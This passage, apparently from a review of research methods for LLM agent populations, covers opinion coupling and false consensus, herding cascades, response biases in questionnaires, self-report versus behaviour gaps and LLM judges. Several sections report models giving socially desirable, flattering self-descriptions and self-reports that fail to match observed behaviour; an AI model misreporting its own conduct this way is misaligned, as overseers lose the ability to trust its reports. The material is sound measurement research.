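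x₁ = 0.5x₂ + 0.5 × 20 and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5 × 80

The solution is 40 and 60. With a coupling of 0.15, the two values settle near 28 and 72, so in this model weak coupling preserves disagreement permanently.

Yang's own data cast doubt on the assumption behind this result. In the models that changed their opinions substantially in group discussions, agents were drawn to their most recent opinion and hardly at all to their first. Disagreement shrinks every round under these conditions. With a coupling of 0.15, the gap between the two agents would fall by 30% a round, from 60 points to less than 2 after ten rounds. Weak coupling would therefore only delay consensus. Yang accordingly limits the claim about lasting disagreement to sparse networks and to agents prompted to hold on to their views.

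Yang found no sign in any of the five models of negative coupling, in which agents move away from opponents. Two opposed communities moved closer by default. They stayed apart only when the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias, so in these tests polarisation came from the instructions.

### A test for false consensus

Agents may also converge because the model biases them all towards the same answer. To detect this, Yang starts populations at different average opinions and regresses the final average on the initial one. If groups with initial averages of 20, 50 and 80 keep those averages, the slope is 1 and the agents have averaged their opinions. If all three groups finish at 60, the slope is 0 and the starting opinions made no difference to the final average.

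In between, suppose the model's own answer p has a pull of η on each agent in every round. Then

final average = (1 − κ) × initial average + κp, where κ = η / (1 − γ)

With a pull of 0.1 and a coupling of 0.5, κ is 0.2. If a group starts at 50 and the model answer is 0, the group finishes at 40. Yang calls this shift of −10 the bias.

Yang used this test to re-examine a 2023 study by Chuang and co-authors, who attributed consensus among agents to an inherent bias towards accurate information. The table shows the bias, in points, for four of the six claims Yang tested.

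| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, all four models averaged their opinions. On settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved to the model's own answer regardless of where the group started, while Gemini still averaged. Yang concludes that the earlier study had treated two mechanisms as one. Yang ran new simulations with newer models rather than reanalysing the original data, so the results show that the two mechanisms exist, but not how much each contributed in 2023.

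The answer to the flat-Earth question is 0, the bottom of the scale, which might distort the result because opinions can't go any lower. Yang therefore added facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is 71. Groups of Qwen agents moved up towards 71 when their average started at 15 and down towards it when it started at 90, and the end of the scale can't explain movement in both directions.

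This kind of consensus is misleading only when it is treated as evidence of social influence. An operator who wants agents to reject the claim that the Earth is flat should prefer Claude's behaviour to Gemini's, but a researcher studying persuasion should avoid questions on which the model already has a firm answer.

### From one neighbour to a group

If coupling is a stable property of a model, it might predict how a whole population behaves. To test this, Yang first measured how far an agent moved towards a group that argued against it in writing, then had groups of six agents discuss an issue in ordinary language.

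| Model | Coupling with one neighbour's number | Coupling with a group's written arguments | Final spread of opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |

Coupling measured one-to-one predicted the reverse of what happened in groups. The two models that moved least in response to a single neighbour reached consensus, and the other three stayed divided. Coupling measured in groups correctly predicted which models would reach consensus. Across sixteen models, including eleven with public weights, groups with stronger coupling ended closer together (correlation between coupling and final spread −0.70, 95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.48).

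The format explains part of the reversal. When Yang replaced the single neighbour's number with a written argument, DeepSeek's coupling fell from 0.43 to 0.27 and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But 0.27 is still far above 0.01, so DeepSeek agents also seem to respond differently to a group. Standard models of opinion change can't reproduce this, because they assume that several neighbours with the same opinion have at least as much influence as one.

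These results need replication. The groups had six to ten agents, and Yang ran the written discussions five times per model. The negative relationship between the two kinds of coupling, measured over 15 models, could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The successful prediction is also less surprising than it sounds, since an agent's response to a group's written arguments resembles one round of the discussion. Still, a researcher who measures influence between two agents should not assume the result applies to ten.

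### Repeated worlds and early choices

An accurate measure of influence may not be enough to predict where a population will end up, because small differences at the start can grow. Researchers can test how much these differences matter by running the same population many times. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using a design from the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs.

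Agents acted one after another. Each saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without information about other agents. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received (weak influence). In another eight, the list also put the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

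Hashemi and colleagues relied mainly on two measures. Let p(i) be a song's share of recommendations in a world with influence, and q(i) its share when agents chose independently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far influence moved the population from its independent judgement:

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i) / q(i)]

Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, over all songs and all pairs of worlds.

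In a simple example with two songs, each gets half the recommendations when agents choose independently. If influence gives the first song 90% in all eight worlds, the divergence is 0.37 and unpredictability is 0, because the outcome has shifted in the same direction every time. If the first song gets 90% in four worlds and the second gets 90% in the other four, the divergence is still 0.37, but unpredictability is 0.46. The result now depends on early events in each world, which a researcher could not detect by running only one.

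Results were more unpredictable for all 13 models when agents saw the counts. The choices of the first 30 agents, about 4% of a world, predicted later results better than the songs' independent popularity did for 12 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the choices of all later agents had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 and 0.118 with independent popularity. For GPT-5, the figures were 0.889 and 0.815.

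Models that reason before answering diverged less from independent judgement on average, and so did models with higher scores on a general capability index. But these models also differ in size and training, so the cause is unclear. When agents could choose 12 songs instead of 4, both divergence and unpredictability fell. An operator could therefore try to limit herding by having each agent examine more options.

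Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether populations corrected themselves, by comparing the songs' popularity in the first and second halves of each world with the ranking from independent choices. In the original human data, the second half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence. The difference in results may partly reflect the task, because the two experiments used different songs, and people listened to songs and downloaded them while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The agents might also have corrected themselves in a longer sequence.

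## Whether questionnaire answers reflect a disposition or the answer format

An agent's answers to a questionnaire may depend mostly on the format, although researchers who use questionnaires assume they depend mostly on the content of the questions. A model might tend to give high numbers, pick the first option in a list or answer "yes", whatever the question is about. Psychologists call such a tendency a response bias. The best-known example in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement.

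### Early evidence

Wording and layout can shift people's answers to surveys. In written surveys, for example, people favour options near the top of the list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether language models' answers shift in the same way. They created 2,578 pairs of questions, each with an original from a long-running American opinion survey and an altered version. Some alterations, such as reversing the options or removing the middle one, are known to change human answers. The others were typos and scrambled letters, which do not affect how people answer.

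Nine models, mostly from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, answered each version of the questions 50 times. No model's answers shifted the way people's do on all five biases tested, and typos significantly changed the answers of every model. Chat models trained on human feedback tended to react less than base models to the changes that affect people, and more to the typos. Corrections that survey researchers developed for people are therefore unlikely to work for models.

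In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured how far three models agreed with statements regardless of content. They scored every item of a 50-item Big Five test so that a high score meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average score on reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, from the average on the other items. A respondent who always chooses 5 gets 5 − 1 = 4 on this measure of "agree bias". The average was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's figure was higher than that of 89% of people, which is not statistically significant.

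The models took a second test with 100 short personas. As in the GPT-4 demonstration described earlier, their answers did not separate into the five traits. Llama 2 had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, but the comparative fit index for a statistical model with one factor per trait was only 0.49, where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. Human answers also fell short, at 0.79, but they came close to an acceptable fit once the statistical model allowed for narrower facets and for acquiescence. The same calculation failed to produce a solution for the language models' answers.

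Another problem is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five test and varied the number of questions in each prompt. When that number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores on the other four traits rose. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with one question per prompt.

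When Salecha and colleagues reworded every item so that agreement indicated less of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, so a tendency to agree can't explain the whole effect. Balancing a questionnaire doesn't remove social desirability bias, because a model that favours socially desirable answers rejects "I worry about things" and accepts "I keep my cool", as a calm person would.

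### Separating the trait from the bias

In the study of 56 models mentioned earlier, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, built their method on a simple model of how a respondent i answers item j:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for forward items, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for reverse-keyed items. If F and R are a respondent's average raw answers to forward and reverse items, and the noise averages out, then

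F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, whereas the bias pushes them in the same direction. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4 on both forward and reverse items on a scale from 1 to 5. It has agreed that it worries about things and that it keeps its cool. Its trait level is 3 + 0/2 = 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 8/2 − 3 = +1. A model that averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait level of 4 and no bias. The agree bias in the 2023 study is twice the bias b used here, so its figure of 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 corresponds to b = +0.75.

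This way of pairing questions also casts doubt on a finding in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun asked five models about legal texts, using several forms of question, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and reports no clear pattern in German or Polish.

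For the "disagree" questions, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral version, such as "valid or void". But "no" to a "disagree" question corresponds to the first option. A respondent without bias would answer "yes" to one question in each agree/disagree pair, or half the time overall. In Braun's English data, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 49% of these questions and the other four models to between 60% and 65%, so four of the five leaned towards "yes" on this measure, although the double negative may have caused errors. The data show that format strongly affects answers but don't establish a general preference for "no".

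### Fifty-six models and 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 models with public weights, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary ones, including three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait or facet. Five came from a 300-item Big Five inventory, with answers from 20,993 people for comparison. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, with comparison data from 1,507 people. In the main condition, the researchers gave the models each item in a fresh prompt, with randomness switched off.

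To find out what makes respondents differ, the researchers correlated the forward and reverse averages across respondents. Leaving noise aside, each average has a variance of V(trait) + V(bias), and the covariance between them is V(bias) − V(trait). The correlation is therefore

r = [V(bias) − V(trait)] / [V(bias) + V(trait)]

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is

V(bias) / [V(bias) + V(trait)] = (1 + r)/2

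The bias share ranges from 0 when only the trait varies (r = −1) to 1 when only the bias varies (r = +1).

| | r for neuroticism | Bias share for neuroticism | Bias share across the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.68 | 84% | 81–90% |
| 20,993 people | −0.82 | 9% | 9–16% |

Models that agree that they worry also tend to agree that they keep their cool, whereas people who agree with the first statement tend to deny the second. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item, but when the researchers excluded them, the correlation between answers to opposing statements stayed positive for all five traits.

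A large bias share doesn't necessarily mean a large bias, because the share also depends on how much the trait varies. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in both people and models. If trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6 in people and 0.1 in models, the bias share is 0.04/0.40 = 10% for people and 0.04/0.05 = 80% for models. Developers train many assistants to behave in similar ways, so small trait differences between them would not be surprising.

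Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near the middle of the trait scale and that most had more bias than a typical person. The proprietary models were less biased than the others, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly double it on openness and extraversion. For these models, how similar their traits are may matter as much as how biased they are. Among the models with public weights, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the difference was not significant for any trait.

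The cause of the bias is unclear. Some of the 56 models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end, so a tendency to agree too readily, which might come from training models to please users, does not seem to explain all of it. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A response bias can therefore be a lasting property of a model, even though it is not what the researcher set out to measure.

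### How bias produces a high alpha

As explained earlier, items worded in the same direction can correlate just because some respondents agree with everything. A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the models do not differ in the trait at all, and an answer consists of the midpoint, the model's bias and random noise. If bias and noise each have a variance of 1, any two forward items correlate at 0.5. For ten forward items,

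α = (10 × 0.5) / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.91

Most researchers would call this scale highly reliable, even though the trait contributes nothing to the differences between models.

Now suppose five of the ten items are reverse-keyed. Scoring flips the answers to these items, so the bias raises five scores and lowers the other five. It cancels out of the total, which has a variance of 10 from noise alone. The item variances still add up to 20, so

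α = (10/9) × (1 − 20/10) = −1.11

The models and their biases are the same in both cases.

Across 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. This relationship was stronger for models (r = −0.95) than for people (r = −0.41). The models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but on balanced instruments the correlations between items were about zero and alpha was negative.

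Excluding reverse-keyed personality items with negations, which models are known to handle poorly, hardly changed the results. The pattern also held in all ten prompting conditions, which varied whether a model saw earlier items, how the researchers extracted its answers and whether they reversed the scale. It was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

The choice of items can also change a model's apparent personality. A model that averages 4 on both forward and reverse-scored neuroticism items looks anxious on a scale made only of forward items (a score of 4) and calm on a scale made only of reverse-scored items (6 − 4 = 2).

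### The same fault in behavioural tasks

Answer format can also affect behavioural tasks, which researchers who distrust questionnaires often prefer. Suppose a model chooses between a safe payment and a gamble, and the gamble is always option B. A model that favours the letter B will look like a risk-taker. If the gamble is option A in half the problems, the same model takes the risk half the time, and its choices no longer show a consistent preference about risk. Among the 29 instruments, behavioural tasks followed the same trend as questionnaires, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. Models were also more biased on the risk instruments as a whole than on the personality inventory.

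There is less evidence on behaviour than on personality, because only three of the 29 instruments were behavioural tasks. In one of these, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. People often avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose, and a model that did the same would appear to favour a label.

If a game's prompt always lists "cooperate" first, the cooperation rate may partly measure a preference for first options. The 58-point drop that Bin Tareaf found after reversing two actions shows how large such effects can be. Researchers can alternate the order with almost no extra effort.

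### What the 56-model study leaves open

Each of the 56 models counts as one respondent in its default state. The study therefore measures differences between models, and a trait that all models share would not appear in the bias share. Meyer and colleagues switched off randomness and recorded one answer per item instead of a distribution of answers, but they doubt that sampling would change effects of this size. The study covers only personality and risk, so it doesn't show whether answers about politics, trust or an agent's own conduct follow the same pattern.

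Half of the models with public weights had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and operators of demanding systems would often choose larger ones. The study included only ten proprietary models, too few to estimate their bias share separately. The researchers also tested these models in only one prompting condition, so the robustness checks don't cover them.

The response model also counts social desirability as part of the trait, so the 10–19% of variation between models that isn't response bias may include differences in how strongly models favour flattering answers.

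### Agents with personas

Meyer and colleagues seem to contradict Serapio-García and colleagues, who found reliability in the mid to high 0.90s with the same 300-item inventory. The inventory has nearly as many reverse-keyed items as forward ones, so response bias alone would have produced an alpha around zero or below. But the two studies varied different things. Serapio-García and colleagues compared each model's answers across prompts with different biographies. Something in the prompts moved forward and reverse answers in opposite directions, which could have been a trait or social desirability, but not a preference for one end of the scale. The results for the base model with an alpha as low as −0.55 are much more consistent with response bias.

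Personas can thus add the trait variation that default models lack. If personas give agents trait levels with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the bias has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across agents, bias accounts for 0.16/1.16 = 14% of the variance, about the same as in people. The 81–90% figure does not apply to such a population.

The bias may remain, however. If all the agents run on one model and share its bias towards agreement, the bias doesn't affect their ranking or the scale's alpha. But if the scale has only forward items, the bias raises every agent's score, as the higher intercept did in the earlier trust example, and distorts comparisons with people or with agents that run on another model.

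*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) provides evidence that personas do not remove all bias. The study gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and position, and asked the models to answer a 68-item work survey as each person. GPT-6 Luna agreed with items more than the employees did, by 0.53 human standard deviations. When a version of GPT-6 Luna returned a probability for each option instead of text, the gap was 1.48. The two versions also received different prompts and may not be identical, so the output format may not account for the whole difference.

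The models' answers to different items were also too strongly correlated, at 0.36 on average for the median model compared with 0.25 for the same 100 employees. Only 13 of the 68 items are reverse-keyed, so a model could produce this result by agreeing more readily as some personas than as others. It could also do so by portraying some personas, such as managers, as more positive about everything at work.

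Personas with more personal detail look more promising. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, built personas from real people's answers to one questionnaire and had three models answer a different questionnaire as those people. For each of 139 pairs of questionnaires, they compared the correlation between the two sets of scores with the correlation in a panel of 2,058 people. The simulated and human correlations correlated at 0.70 to 0.73 and had the same sign in 83–87% of pairs. Some of the human correlations were negative, which a uniform tendency to agree would not reproduce.

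Predictions for individuals were much weaker. The average correlation between a persona's score on the second questionnaire and the real person's score was only 0.15 to 0.21. For one model, it rose to 0.42 when personas included answers to 14 questionnaires. Because the personas contain people's answers, they also show each person's response style, such as a habit of agreeing with almost everything. A model may copy that style as well as the person's traits.

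### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to give the same few hundred personas to several models, have them answer a balanced questionnaire, and calculate r between the forward and reverse items within each model. A value near the human −0.8 would show that item content accounts for most of the differences between agents. A positive value would mean that the results for default models extend to agents with personas.

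For agents without personas, researchers could estimate each model's trait level from one balanced questionnaire and check whether the models rank in the same order on a second. If they do, the models have stable differences that response bias had obscured. These differences may be small, so the test would need many items and more than ten capable models. Neither result would show whether the corrected scores predict what agents do.

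Meyer and colleagues also suggest an easier remedy, which they say is untested. Instead of rewriting half the items, a researcher reverses the option labels on half of them, so that 5 means "strongly agree" on some items and "strongly disagree" on others. Reversing the labels on every item doesn't help, because a preference for high numbers still pushes all the answers in the same direction.

This remedy would work against some biases but not others. The table shows the correctly scored results of three imaginary respondents on a five-point scale.

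| Item | Always picks 5 | Always strongly agrees | Has a very high trait level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 5 means "strongly agree" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Forward, 1 means "strongly agree" | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Reverse, 5 means "strongly agree" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Reverse, 1 means "strongly agree" | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a questionnaire contains only the two kinds of forward item, a respondent that always picks 5 averages 3, so the remedy works in that case. But a respondent that agrees with everything still averages 5, the same as one with a very high trait level. Using all four kinds of item separates these three respondents and shows whether a model tends to pick a particular number or to agree with statements.

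Even this design would not rule out social desirability bias, since a model that gives flattering answers would respond like the last respondent in the table on any desirable trait. Researchers could test for this bias by asking each item alone and then in a batch of 20, as Salecha and colleagues did. They could also write items that offer a choice between two equally respectable actions.

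## Whether self-reports and AI judges agree with observed behaviour

A questionnaire can be free of response bias and still predict an agent's behaviour poorly. To check its predictive validity, researchers compare its scores with a separate measure of behaviour, called the criterion. The criterion is often a rating by people or language models of how cautious or helpful the agent was, based on what it wrote.

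### How strong a correlation can be

Ratings contain errors, and no questionnaire can predict random errors. If r_xx is the reliability of the questionnaire, r_yy is the reliability of the criterion and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_xx × r_yy)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.62, even a perfect relationship between them would produce a correlation of only about 0.78, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.39 would therefore suggest a true one of 0.39/0.78 = 0.5.

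Researchers can estimate the reliability of the ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two averages across models. This correlation, h, estimates the reliability of only half the ratings, so researchers use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2h/(1 + h), to estimate the reliability of the full set. If h is 0.45, the estimated reliability of the full set is 0.90/1.45, or about 0.62.

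### Self-descriptions of 25 models

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as declining ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. The items were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

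From the 240 statements, Contreras extracted five factors, which are groups of items whose answers vary together, and kept the 100 items that belonged most clearly to one factor:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and giving structured, engaged answers.
- Deference: keeping to the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: giving original and opinionated answers.
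- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The models' scores were very consistent. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15. The same five factors appeared in both halves of the data, but a statistical model with these factors fitted the answers poorly (a comparative fit index of 0.65), so five may not be the right number.

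To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. One asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited a strong opinion but didn't require one. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 replies. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on all five factors, but no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

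The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column divides the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings by its ceiling.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
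| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People's ratings and AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so they must reflect real differences between models. Self-reports, however, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, the trait on which people's ratings were most reliable and agreed best with the judges'. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

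Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the ceiling, but the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-keyed items, so a tendency to agree with items could affect the scores. Models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (correlation with word count 0.12), but they made somewhat more offers to continue (0.35). This suggests that the scale partly measures unrequested extras rather than length.

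Contreras kept the five-point agreement scale but replaced the human personality items, and still found a gap between self-report and behaviour. Most earlier studies that found this gap had used human personality tests, so supporters of self-reports could attribute it to the Big Five. Contreras's result shows that borrowed human constructs can't be the whole explanation.

The five factors come from how models describe themselves, and models' behaviour may vary in other ways. Song and colleagues instead built their list of 23 habits from records of agents at work. A questionnaire about those habits would be a fairer test of whether agents can report on their own behaviour.

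### The limits of a sample of 25

Contreras's results rule out a moderate correlation on average, but not for every factor, because the intervals for responsiveness and boldness reach 0.46 and 0.47. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 with 80% power would take about 50 models. The effective sample is also smaller than 25, because models from one developer share data and training methods. For deference, there was little variation to explain, since every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale.

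Like the study of 56 models, this one compares models in their default state. It doesn't show whether self-reports would distinguish a cautious agent from a reckless one when both run on the same model with different personas.

### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues tested questionnaires designed for humans against tasks that resemble ordinary use. They gave 17 models established scales for sexism, symbolic racism and moral values. In the sexism task, models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers searched the letters for stereotyped words. In the racism task, models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were. In the morality task, models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

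How consistently the models answered depended on what the researchers changed. When they paraphrased items, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the answer options reduced consistency much more. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism scale stayed the same, as did 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's on the racism scale.

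Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. The correlation between sexism and racism scores, for example, was 0.47. But the scores did not match behaviour. Morality scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour, and sexism and racism scores had negative ones, so models that scored lower on sexism or racism tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous, a stereotype that can count against them in hiring.

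Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain why larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism scale but show more racial bias in their recommendations.

The evidence that the correlations are negative is weaker than the evidence that they are not positive. The behavioural comparison included only 16 models, so a correlation must be about 0.5 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero. It also used only one task per construct, and the task for sexism, which examined the adjectives a model chose in letters, is a narrow measure. Even so, a developer who relied on the questionnaires would have no good evidence that a low-scoring model was safe to use.

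### From a survey to a conversation

Unlike the previous two studies, *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) had agents talk to one another. It tested whether agents' survey answers predict how their conversations turn out. Each agent had a demographic persona and, in some cases, an instruction to favour one side of a topic. In a survey it took alone, each agent first rated a statement such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes/no questions about how easily others sway it. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic for up to five turns each, and an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

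The researchers derived six expectations from research on people and tested them on nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters.

| Expectation | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Agents with similar preferences agree more | 5 of 9 |
| Instructions to take a firm stance raise agreement between like-minded agents and lower it between opponents | 1 of 9 |
| Two agents that both strongly reject the statement agree more than agents with different views | 0 of 9 |
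| With identical preferences, the topic makes no difference | 0 of 9 |
| More open agents agree more | 7 of 9 |
| Opponents agree least when they are least open | 1 of 9 |

The first result supports self-reports more strongly than anything in Contreras's table. In conversations between Gemma 3 12B agents, average agreement fell from 3.76 when preferences were identical to 1.90 when they were opposite. This is partly because the survey asked about the exact topic of the conversation, and the same instructions influenced both the survey answers and the conversation. An agent told to "like Pepsi and abhor Coca-Cola" will probably say so in both.

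Mooney and colleagues conclude from the other tests that agents reproduce surface trends but are not behaviourally coherent. For example, Gemma agents that shared a strong liking had an average agreement of 4.8, compared with 2.6 for those that shared a strong dislike.

However, some of this difference may come from the judge. In one published conversation, two agents both say they prefer autumn to spring, but the judge scores their agreement at 2 out of 5 on every turn. In another, both agents argue that immigration harms the country, and the judge gives them a final score of 1, meaning complete disagreement. The judge may have mistaken the agents' shared rejection of a statement for disagreement with each other. Such errors would make agents with a shared dislike look incoherent, and could also create differences between topics. Every model failed the tests for these two problems. The researchers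 showed the judge five scored examples but report no comparison of its scores with human ratings.

The openness score counts "yes" answers, but "yes" indicates less openness on two of the nine questions, such as whether the agent stands firm on well-researched decisions. An easily swayed agent would score 7 and a stubborn one 2, while an agent that answered "yes" to everything would get the highest score, 9. This makes the two tests that use the score hard to interpret.

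There are also clear failures that neither problem explains. In one conversation, an agent that had expressed the strongest possible preference for beaches over mountains in the survey told its partner that it preferred mountains. The judge correctly scored this as agreement. Conversation can evidently lead agents to contradict their survey answers, at least with these small models, but the study's pass rates probably exaggerate how often this happens.

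### Language models as judges

People can read only a small share of what a large agent population writes, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges. Zhou and co-authors introduced an influential early design, SOTOPIA, in 2024. It places agents in role-played social situations and rates each agent on seven dimensions: how well it achieves its goal, behaves believably, gains knowledge, keeps secrets, maintains relationships, follows social rules, and benefits materially.

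Fu and colleagues adapted this approach for Sentipolis, the simulated town whose agents have a stored emotional state. They rated conversations on empathy, emotional appropriateness, emotional continuity, believability, communication and social rules. Because a judge may favour text from its own model family, they used three judges from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The judges ranked results similarly, with correlations between pairs of judges from 0.77 to 0.95.

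Even with high correlations of this kind, judges can disagree about the result of an experiment. One aim was to test whether stored emotions make agents more emotionally consistent over time. For agents based on Grok, Claude rated emotional consistency 30% higher with stored emotions than without them, DeepSeek rated it 10% higher, and GPT-5.1 rated it 6% lower. A researcher using only one judge could have reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on the judge.

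Fu and colleagues also had linguists rate a subset of the conversations. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But this figure pools three human raters with one AI judge, Claude. Three of the six possible pairs of raters are two people, so strong agreement between people raises the figure however the judge rates. The separate figures for people and the judge, 0.73 for believability and 0.63 for appropriateness, are more informative. Almost no conversation in the subset broke a social rule, so the check could not test the judge on that criterion.

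How well an AI judge can replace human raters also depends on what researchers want to score. On the 300 replies that people rated in Contreras's study, people's and judges' average scores for each model correlated at 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. For individual replies, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.14. Judges are therefore more useful for comparing averages over many replies than for deciding whether one agent deferred to another in one exchange.

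### Biases that judges share

Averaging the ratings of several judges reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. Suppose a judge's rating is the sum of the true quality of a reply, a preference for a certain style that all judges share, and the judge's own random error. If these are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, two judges correlate with each other at 2/2.25 = 0.89, but each correlates with true quality at only 1/√2.25 = 0.67. Averaging an unlimited number of judges raises this to 1/√2 = 0.71.

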